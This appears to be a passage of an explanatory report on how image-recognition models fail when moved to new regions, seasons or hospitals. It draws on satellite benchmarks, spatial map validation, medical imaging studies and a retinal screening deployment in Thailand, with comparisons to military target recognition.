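Some detectors are harder to evade. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) describes one that caught nearly all manipulated images that fooled the classifier, and still caught about 85% under the more effective of two attacks designed to evade it. But an opponent can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give about an 80% chance of at least one success, and the opponent could then reuse whatever had worked. A different kind of attack might also succeed more often than the two tested.

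Most of these experiments give the attacker more control than soldiers have when they paint a truck. The attacker can alter individual pixels, while a painted truck has to fool a camera from many angles and in changing light. The attacker can also often query the detector or see how it works. Russian crews mostly learn from which trucks come back, which is slow and depends heavily on chance. But drones crash, and one that carries its recognition model on board could give the enemy a copy to test camouflage against, so keeping the detector secret protects it only temporarily. Making the system abstain may also be enough to get a convoy through.

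## Satellite images across continents and seasons

Civilian satellite research can show how a new place or a later date affects a recognition model when no opponent is hiding or disguising what it looks for, such as shopping malls and forests. This research is also much more open than Project Maven, because researchers publish the images, labels and scores, and others can repeat a test with newer models. In the best-known of these tests, large pretrained models have raised accuracy in the worst-scoring region by 10 to 20 points since 2020. Training a much smaller network on more recent images raised it by 16 points.

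### Functional Map of the World

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten tests of how well a model handles a change in its data, such as images from a new hospital or new wildlife cameras. One test uses Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images from more than 200 countries. The model must assign each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge or educational institution.

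The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013, and the test set has 22,108 from 2016 onward, with no locations in common. Koh and colleagues report a model's average accuracy and its accuracy in whichever of five regions it does worst. All five regions appear in the training set, so this is an easier test than moving to a continent the model wasn't trained on, but far fewer images come from Africa and Oceania than from the other regions.

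The 2020 baseline was DenseNet-121, a network that had first learned from ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues tested it on later images and also on unfamiliar locations from the training years:

| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

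The network did better in Africa than in Europe on the older images, but on the newer ones it lost 37 points in Africa and at most 11 anywhere else. Someone who tested every region only on old images, or looked only at the average score on new ones, would have missed this failure. A military could make the same mistake if it tests a model in a new region and then in a new season, but never in both at once.

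A shortage of African training images does not fully explain the loss of accuracy there, because Oceania also had few and lost much less. Koh and colleagues suspect that African infrastructure is less like that of the well-covered regions and may have changed more over the period. Label shift may also contribute, since the African images show many more single-unit homes and fewer recreational facilities. Koh and colleagues also checked whether a new satellite, WorldView-3, caused the decline, but accuracy fell gradually and did not drop when its images arrived in 2014.

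The newer images might also be harder. To test this, Koh and colleagues trained the same network on the same number of images, but took half of them from 2013 onward. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so at least 16 points of the loss came from unfamiliarity. The new accuracy was still about 10 points below that of the worst region on the old images. As with the TNO infrared detector, the remaining gap may reflect harder images or too little new training data.

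Three training methods meant to cope with distribution shift scored between 30.0% and 31.7% in the worst region, slightly below ordinary training. They treated years as the groups to be balanced, so the experiment did not test whether giving African images more weight would have helped.

### What larger models recovered

Most later attempts replaced DenseNet with CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Without any training on FMoW, CLIP scores 20.4% on the older images and 18.7% in the worst region on the newer ones. The difference is small only because the model does badly everywhere. Researchers therefore fine-tune it by continuing its training on FMoW images.

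Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026), in *Proposal2Adapter*, went a step further. They trained a second network to look at a small batch of unlabeled images from a new setting and compute an adjustment to CLIP's weights. This takes one pass through the network and no retraining. They also list results for L2C, an earlier method that adapts CLIP from a few unlabeled images. The scores below are for images from 2016 onward, and the last row is the DenseNet control from 2020:

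| Model | All images | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, trained on older images | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3% | 39.4% |
| CLIP with Proposal2Adapter | 59.0% | 46.5% |
| Larger CLIP with L2C | 61.4% | 46.7% |
| DenseNet-121, half newer images | 57.4% | 48.6% |

Proposal2Adapter narrowed the gap between the average and the worst region from 20.7 points to 12.5. But the old DenseNet did better in the worst region when half of its training images were recent. Including recent images in CLIP's training data would make the comparison fairer and show how much of its remaining loss comes from unfamiliarity.

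*AutoFT* (2024) reports a higher worst-region score, 51.8%, with a larger CLIP model. It used up to 1,000 labeled images from the years between the training and test periods to tune how the model learned, so it too benefited from later data. Among the earlier results it lists, DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network, reached 42.8% with a DenseNet-121, so some of the improvement did not require a large pretrained model.

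The best fine-tuned model in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) scored 69.2% on the older images and 42.8% in the worst region, a drop of 26.4 points, compared with 27.4 for the original DenseNet. CLIP raised accuracy by about ten points in both conditions, so the drop stayed almost the same.

*DA-MergeLoRA* (2026) reports the highest worst-case score, 52.3%, but it may not be comparable with the others. Its simplest baseline, one fine-tuned CLIP model with no adaptation, scored 51.0%, while a very similar baseline scored 39.5% in Kamakshidasan and colleagues' tests. A possible reason is that *DA-MergeLoRA* treats each year as a separate setting, so its worst case may be the worst year and not the worst region. The method also adapts CLIP using unlabeled images from the new setting, but replacing them with a fixed set of learned numbers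 lowered the score on FMoW by only 0.3 points.

Such images matter more in other tasks. When Kamakshidasan and colleagues gave their method pictures from the wrong wildlife camera, its score fell by 22 to 24 points on a 100-point scale. Four pictures from the right camera worked nearly as well as 16. A recognition system could collect four pictures within seconds of arriving in a new theater, but it would first have to detect the move, or it might keep using an adjustment made for the old theater.

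Pretraining on satellite images is not clearly better than pretraining on ordinary ones. In *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test of how well models classify critical infrastructure, the best fine-tuned model was DINOv3, pretrained on natural images. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.579, higher than those of the models built for Earth observation. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The ranking uses overall scores, so it does not show which model's score would drop least in a new region.

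### New countries, crops and seasons

*OT on the Map* (2026), which measures how much image data differ between places, groups FMoW images by country rather than continent because conditions vary so much within each continent. It keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, so it leaves out the places with the least data, where a model probably needs the most improvement.

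Another WILDS test does hold out whole countries. The task is to estimate household wealth from satellite images of villages in 23 African countries, and the training data exclude the test countries. Koh and colleagues measured the correlation between estimates and survey results separately in urban and rural areas and took the lower figure. It was 0.45, compared with 0.60 for a model that had also trained on images from the test countries. Concept shift could explain some of the loss. In Kenya and Uganda, households with metal roofs tend to be richer than those with thatched roofs, but in another country they may be poorer.

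A similar problem appears in the WILDS wheat test, in which a detector must find individual heads of wheat in photographs of fields. A detector trained on European images scored 49.6% on North American ones, while one trained on images from both continents scored 63.3%. Wheat varieties, light and growing conditions differ between the continents. Farmers also plant more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, but both detectors were tested on the same fields, so density alone cannot explain the 14-point difference.

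These comparisons do not isolate season, because FMoW's split by year presumably leaves summer and winter images in both the training and test sets. To isolate it, researchers would need to train one model on summer images and another on winter images of the same places, then test both on winter images. They could build such a test from FMoW, which records the date and coordinates of every image, if they accounted for the reversed seasons in the Southern Hemisphere.

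Because forests change slowly, makers of environmental maps can often combine many years of satellite images into one composite, in which seasonal differences should mostly disappear. This does not work for a truck, which may stay in one place for only a few minutes.

### Damage from unfamiliar disasters

Maven's models could not distinguish an intact tank from one without a turret. Civilian researchers study a similar problem with *xBD* (2019), a public collection of paired satellite images showing buildings before and after several types of disaster. It labels each building as undamaged, slightly damaged, heavily damaged or destroyed. The xView2 competition used it to compare damage-assessment models.

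Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024), in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, tested the competition's winner and a simplified version of it on a different, non-overlapping split of the data. Both did much worse, especially on the two middle categories, minor and major damage. These categories are hard even in familiar conditions. In *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026), a baseline trained and tested on xBD had F1 scores (out of 100) of 95.2 for undamaged buildings and 86.7 for destroyed ones, but 73.0 for major damage and 57.4 for minor damage.

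The usual overall damage score is the harmonic mean of these four numbers:

4 / (1/95.2 + 1/57.4 + 1/73.0 + 1/86.7) = 75.2

A harmonic mean drops sharply when any of its terms is low. If the minor-damage score fell to 10 and the others stayed the same, the overall score would fall to about 29. A single category can therefore cause a poor overall score after a move, and the model might still be useful for finding collapsed buildings.

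The same researchers took models trained on xBD and tested them on three other datasets, covering floods in Pakistan, Hurricane Ida and an earthquake in Turkey. Performance dropped significantly on all three, and their improvements to the model recovered only part of the loss. Models trained only on the Pakistan floods generally transferred worse than those trained on xBD, which is larger and covers more kinds of disaster.

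A spurious cue, the condition of neighboring buildings, probably contributes to such failures. *xFBD* (2022) points out that neighboring buildings in xBD tend to have the same label, since a flood or fire rarely hits just one house. The researchers inserted a single damaged building into each image of an undamaged neighborhood, and the top five xView2 models were surprisingly bad at detecting it. The models had apparently learned to classify a building partly by its neighbors, which works after a hurricane but would be a serious weakness after a missile strike on one building in an intact street.

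### Two ways to test a map

Researchers also disagree about how to test a model that produces a map. The usual method, cross-validation, repeats the held-out test several times, each time holding out a different random group of sites. But a site held out at random is often much like nearby training sites, just as neighboring video frames are alike. Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warned that ecologists who ignore this similarity seriously underestimate their models' errors.

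In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how large the effect can be. They used measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to calculate the weight of living wood in about 60,000 one-kilometer squares of forest. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict that weight from satellite, climate and terrain data.

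When Ploton and colleagues held out squares at random, the model explained 53% of the variation in the weight of wood. When they divided the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held out a whole cluster at a time, it explained 14%. Its typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, hardly better than the 82 they got by predicting the average everywhere. In another test, they removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. The share of variation explained fell to about 15% at 50 kilometers and almost to zero beyond 100.

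A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data. Ploton and colleagues found that those data could be used to locate a square to within about 25 kilometers. The model could therefore predict a square's weight of wood from its approximate location and the values for nearby training squares. Radar classifiers similarly identified vehicles in MSTAR from the patch of grass around them.

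*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) argues that holding out whole areas has no theoretical basis as a measure of a map's accuracy, although it accepts that random holdouts are also deficient when the sites are clustered. It proposes probability sampling instead, which means choosing check sites at random from the entire mapped area, visiting them, and calculating the error there.

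The objection makes sense because most of a map may lie close to training sites. Suppose that Ploton and colleagues' model errs by 56.5 tonnes near its training squares and 77.5 far from them. If 80% of the map is near, the overall error is:

√(0.8 × 56.5² + 0.2 × 77.5²) = 61 tonnes per hectare

If only 20% is near, it is 74. Holding out distant clusters would give 77.5 for both maps, which is too pessimistic, especially for the first.

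The two sides are answering different questions. Probability sampling measures a particular map's overall accuracy, while holding out distant areas estimates how well the model will do in a place that supplied no training data, which is what a force changing theaters needs to know. Probability sampling in the new country would measure the accuracy there directly, but someone would have to check randomly chosen sites, some of them perhaps behind enemy lines.

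### The area of applicability

Neither kind of test shows which parts of a new map to distrust. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark them without knowing any right answers there. They call the part of a map where a model's tested error should still hold its "area of applicability". The calculation has five steps:

1. Put all the model's inputs, such as temperature and rainfall, on a common scale by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation.
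2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model, so that differences in irrelevant inputs count for little.
3. For each new location, find the distance to the most similar training point, and divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Calculate the same index for every training point, but measure only to training points that were in a different group during cross-validation. Use the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold.
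5. Mark every location whose index is above the threshold as outside the area of applicability.

In symbols, the index for a new location *k* is:

DI_k = min_i √( Σ_j w_j² (x_kj − x_ij)² ) / d̄

Here x_kj is the scaled value of input *j* at the new location, x_ij is its value at training point *i*, w_j is the input's importance, and d̄ is the average distance between training points. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's examples, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, which gives an index of 1.07. The new location is therefore farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

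Shaya's check on radar angles works on the same principle, but the dissimilarity index can combine dozens of conditions. "Distance" here means difference in conditions, so a valley 2,000 kilometers away with a similar climate can be closer than a nearby mountain peak.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. They invented the quantity to be predicted, so they knew its true value everywhere. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. They examined one task in detail, with 50 training points and a quantity that ran from 0 to 1. The cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The error for the whole map was 0.10, which implies that only about 4% of it lay outside. Leaving that part blank would have removed the worst predictions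 and kept nearly all of the map.

The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error at each location, or 0.62 without the weights for importance. Mapmakers often use a different warning sign, disagreement among the trees of a random forest, but its pattern did not match the errors in this test. Beyond the training data, the trees can all give the same wrong answer.

The method also helps reconcile the two kinds of cross-validation. In a further simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random holdouts gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area of applicability, where the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a much larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was roughly right for its own area, so the lower one is misleading only if applied to the whole map.

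The link between the index and the error is likely to be weaker on real maps than in the simulations, where the inputs almost completely determined the answer and unfamiliar conditions were the main source of error. In the forests that Ploton and colleagues studied, the inputs were only weakly related to the weight of wood. A distant forest could therefore fall inside the area of applicability and still get a poor prediction. Falling inside that area means only that the model should perform as well as it did in cross-validation, and that performance may itself be poor.

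The index also depends on a single nearest neighbor, so one odd training point can make a whole region look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software for the method and adds a count of how many training points lie within the threshold. Predictions are likely to be more reliable at a location with 200 similar training points than at one with a single similar point.

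The method can detect a change of season only if its inputs vary with the season. Current temperature or snow cover will place winter data far from a summer training set, but ten-year averages will give the same index in January as in July. The method cannot detect concept shift, such as a change in what a metal roof indicates about a household. A network that works directly from images has no short list of inputs to compare, so a similar check has to measure distances between the features the network computes.

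## Medical image models moved between hospitals

Hospitals differ in many of the ways that theaters do. They use different scanners and tissue-staining methods, see different mixes of patients, and have doctors who differ in whom they send for which test. Medicine also offers better evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when it moves, because a laboratory test, a biopsy or a specialist's reading often shows later whether the model was right.

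### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. It scored each model by AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how reliably the model ranks patients with pneumonia above patients without it.

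| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The two models trained at a single site scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when each was tested on images from the other's hospital. Neither scored significantly lower on the Indiana images, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise.

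At each hospital, the combined model did about as well as the model trained there alone. Most of its advantage on the pooled images, where it scored 0.931 (last row), came from telling the two hospitals apart. This helped because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because it took most of its images with portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

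A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient does well on the pooled images. If *a* is the share of pneumonia patients who came from Mount Sinai and *b* is the share of other patients who did, the rule's AUC is:

½ + ½(a − b) ≈ ½ + ½(0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. A network can follow this rule only if it can recognize the hospital from the image, so they trained one to try. It correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

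To test whether differing disease rates caused the trouble, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
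| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals moved apart, the model's score at those hospitals rose and its score in Indiana fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because it is based on only 39 cases. The fall does appear regardless of which training hospital has more pneumonia.

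A military that pooled images from a theater with many tanks and one with hardly any would create the same cue. The model could score well by recognizing the terrain. Reporting a separate score for each theater would expose this, as it did for the two hospitals.

The cue can also exist within a single site. A network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

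### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from similar data. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Since no source supplied both kinds of image, any feature that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

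When the researchers tested the model on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half its predictive performance, presumably meaning half its margin over guessing. They considered whether concept shift had caused the drop, because some patients in Valencia had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. Counting only patients whose radiologists had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

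They then swapped the left-right markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and its odds for the infected patient fell by a factor of about 280. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture raised the odds about 700-fold. These are individual examples, but swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

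Models trained in Valencia also did badly on the other collection, although all their training images came from one region. The positive images from that region came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, so a network could still use differences between hospitals to tell the two classes apart.

Domain adaptation would probably not have helped, because when images of infected and uninfected patients come from different sources, training a network to ignore the source also trains it to ignore signs of disease. Testing at a new hospital can also miss some spurious cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between infected and uninfected patients in both collections, so a model could rely on positioning and still pass the test.

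Better data collection can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to look for particular cues. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the faulty models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on a laboratory test.

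### Tissue slides from a fifth hospital

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. A model must decide whether the center of a patch contains tumor. In the version that Koh and colleagues prepared for the WILDS benchmark, half the patches in each test have tumor, so a model cannot use disease rates as a cue.

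Ten training runs on three of the hospitals used the same network and differed only in the random starting point and the order of the data. Average accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from those hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, chosen because its slides looked the most different. Adding a single slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy on its other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least 11.9 points of the loss came from unfamiliarity. The three special training methods that had not helped with the satellite images did not help here either, scoring between 59.5% and 68.4% at the fifth hospital.

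The ten runs also varied widely at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. But they varied at the training hospitals too (5.2 points), so this experiment alone does not show that models that perform equally well there can perform differently at a new hospital. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) provides clearer evidence. Five runs of another network barely differed at the training hospitals, where their AUC was about 0.998, but at a new hospital they averaged 0.754 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A buyer who used scores from the training hospitals to pick the best run for the new one would therefore have been choosing almost at random.

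Here the cause was mostly color. Pathologists stain tissue with two dyes, one blue-purple and one pink, and laboratories prepare and apply them differently. The same researchers used a physical model in which the darkness of each pixel depends on the dyes' colors (W) and the amount of each dye present (C):

optical density = W · C

Software can estimate W and C from a patch, keep C, which describes the tissue, and replace W with the dye colors of a reference patch from a training hospital. When every patch was redrawn this way, the AUC at the new hospital rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001. The software needed no labels from that hospital and no advance knowledge of its dyes. A random change of color lowered the AUC to 0.631.

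This worked because engineers knew what had changed and had an equation for it. A similar correction might work for a thermal camera that renders every scene brighter than the previous camera did, but no equation can convert images of jungle into images of desert.

### Larger models and what they still recognize

Results from ordinary training on Camelyon17 have also improved since 2020. In *HypCBC* (2026), ordinary training reached 94.0% at the fifth hospital, with a spread of 0.2 points, probably because it started from a stronger network. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the original recipe and still got only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new hospitals.

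*PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) tested eight foundation models by training a simple classifier on top of each at one hospital and using it at another. Averaged over all 20 moves between the five hospitals, AUC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was trained on tissue slides. With an AUC as high as Virchow2's, the move hardly matters for this task.

The features of pathology foundation models still reveal which hospital an image came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models and found that the hospital was easier to predict from a model's features than the type of cancer. Classifiers built on those features tended to err by confusing an image with others from the same hospital. This weakness is unlikely to cause many errors on Camelyon17, because tumor is equally common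 at every hospital in the test. It might cause more at a real hospital with unusual patients.

Further training can make a model less likely to group images by hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used images of the same tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners, and trained each model to produce matching features for the same piece of tissue. Among the images each model placed close together, the researchers counted neighbors with the same diagnosis from another hospital and neighbors with another diagnosis from the same hospital. The first group's share of the total rose from 0.47 to 0.84 for the weakest of seven models and from 0.86 to 0.91 for the strongest. The researchers also used this measure to decide when to stop training, which somewhat inflates the gains. Several models became less well calibrated.

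Koyun's results suggest that calibration depends on whether the move succeeds. He moved models between diagnostic tasks as well as between hospitals, and most of the moves between tasks failed. When AUC after the move was below 0.85, adding training labels from the old site worsened calibration at the new one in 86% to 88% of cases. When AUC was above 0.85, it did so in at most 8%. More data from familiar conditions can therefore make a failing model's confidence scores less reliable.

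### How often models lose accuracy

Some loss of performance is normal when a model is tested on images from outside its original source, but the famous failures are not typical. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed studies that had run such tests. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, over 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse, and 24% did substantially worse.

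The true rate may be higher, because researchers choose where to test and may not publish a bad result. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, found that only 77 had validated their results on outside data.

A newer but much smaller review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers six models. All did slightly worse on outside data, and specificity often fell the most, which means more false alarms. One, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, lost much of its specificity on older ones.

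Losses can also be small on average. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a combined AUC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones, though the two figures come from different studies. Sensitivity fell more, from 89% to 83%, so the models missed a larger share of cancers in the external tests.

*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reviews models for a cancer of the eye. Three of the studies it covers tested models on outside patients, and none found a large drop in performance. One model's AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because the new patients differed in how often a benign growth became cancerous. A good score after a move may therefore mean only that the new cases are easier.

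### When the hospital itself changes

Conditions can become unfamiliar to a model even when it stays at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the pandemic's first year and 0.67 on a set from a period that ended almost a year later. The periods overlap, so time may not explain the whole drop, but vaccines, treatments and the virus all changed during those months.

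A hospital can catch such losses before they affect patients by running a silent trial, in which the model is run on current cases but doctors don't act on its answers. In *The silent trial*, a model that detected obstructed kidneys in young children did much worse than in development. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Age and kidney side were plausible explanations for the loss, but giving the model that information barely helped.

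Replacing a scanner can cause a subtler problem. The model may still rank patients correctly, so its AUC stays the same, while all its scores shift upward and many more patients cross the threshold for follow-up. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a correction called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, which needs no correct answers from the new scanner. The idea is to match the new distribution of scores to the old one:

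corrected score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(score))

F gives the share of patients at or below a score. Suppose 8% of patients scored above 0.60 on the old scanner, and 8% now score above 0.72. The correction turns 0.72 into 0.60, and the hospital again calls back 8% of patients.

Matching the old distribution is correct only if the patients have not changed. If the disease has become twice as common, the matching hides part of the increase. Likewise, if a military used this method on a tank detector and an enemy massed its armor for an attack, the correction could treat the extra detections as a sensor fault.

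### Monitoring after approval

Hospitals can also watch for changes continuously. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, long used in factories to monitor production. Software plots a figure such as the model's weekly error rate and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Staff then look for the cause, such as a new scanner or a change in how doctors record diagnoses. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that tracking accuracy requires someone to label new images periodically. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, instead tested three methods for detecting changes in the images themselves. They ran a simulation on past data, so their study does not show that using such a detector in a hospital would have protected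 patients.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these models as medical devices. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the agency explained how a manufacturer can describe future changes to a model, such as retraining it for new scanners, in the original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring performance after sale. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

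*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, has no way to report distribution shift, because a change in a model's inputs is not an "adverse event". A hospital that noticed its patients no longer resembled the training data could not use the database to warn others.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

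Correcting the dye colors of tissue slides works partly because no one is trying to defeat the correction. A Russian crew, by contrast, can repaint a truck once Ukrainian developers have adapted their software to its stripes.

Hospitals also find out about many of their errors. A biopsy can settle a doubtful image within weeks, and a patient whose cancer the model missed will often return with symptoms. A military may never learn about a tank its software missed, and a strike can destroy the evidence of what the target was. Some medical labels are also unreliable. Zech and colleagues, for example, took theirs from radiologists' reports rather than confirmed diagnoses. But medical labels are usually better than those an air force can get from a battlefield it does not control.

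The last difference is how much time people have to check the model's output. A radiologist can read the same X-ray the model did, compare it with last year's and order another test. An analyst studying satellite images of a port may have hours for similar checks, but the crew of an air defense battery may have seconds. A silent trial is still possible in both settings before the fighting starts, provided that someone can later establish what was in the sensor's view.

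## Retinal screening in Thailand and the cost of refused images

Hospitals have also tried recognition models that can give no result for some images. In December 2018, clinics in Thailand began testing a Google model that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease and rejects those of poor quality. The rejections probably prevented some wrong diagnoses. But many clinics had poor lighting, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. At first, each rejection led to an automatic referral to a specialist.

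### The model and its quality check

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), it has 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists. Half of them work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 kilometers from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practice.

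Nurses photograph patients' retinas at local clinics and send the images to a specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses emailing normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks. Specialists typically replied within one or two weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes, with over 90% accuracy.

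The model can also label an image "ungradable". *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that blurs or dark areas may hide the anatomy needed for a definite result. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the model was trained on high-quality scans and that Google designed it to reject images below a certain quality.

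### What a refusal meant in the clinics

Over eight months, Beede's team observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in two provinces. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the model rejected an image, they had to tell the patient to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing rejected photographs. They were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in the image and thought the trip was unnecessary.

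The software could leave a patient with a poor photograph worse off. Previously, a specialist looked at the emailed image before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. With the software, a refused image was enough to trigger a referral.

Slow internet also caused delays, because the clinics had to upload every image for processing. One nurse said that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients." The service could fail even when the model worked, as with Maven's data crossing the Atlantic.

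Google's researchers then changed what happens after the model abstains. Eye specialists would review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and refer patients only when necessary. This reduced unnecessary travel without requiring a more accurate model or a looser quality threshold.

It is hard to say whether the threshold was too strict. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022), retinal specialists examined 19,408 older images from Thailand's national screening program, taken with cameras of 2 to 18 megapixels, and 4,057 of them, or 21%, were classed as ungradable. Google's model may therefore have rejected about as many images as specialists would have, though the clinics and years differed. It could still have rejected different images, and the nurses clearly disagreed with some of its choices.

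### Accuracy on the images it accepted

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report on 7,651 patients whom nine Thai clinics screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The dates suggest that this is the trial Beede's team was observing. As a precaution, regional retinal specialists also read every image. For retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, the results were:

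| | Google's model | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

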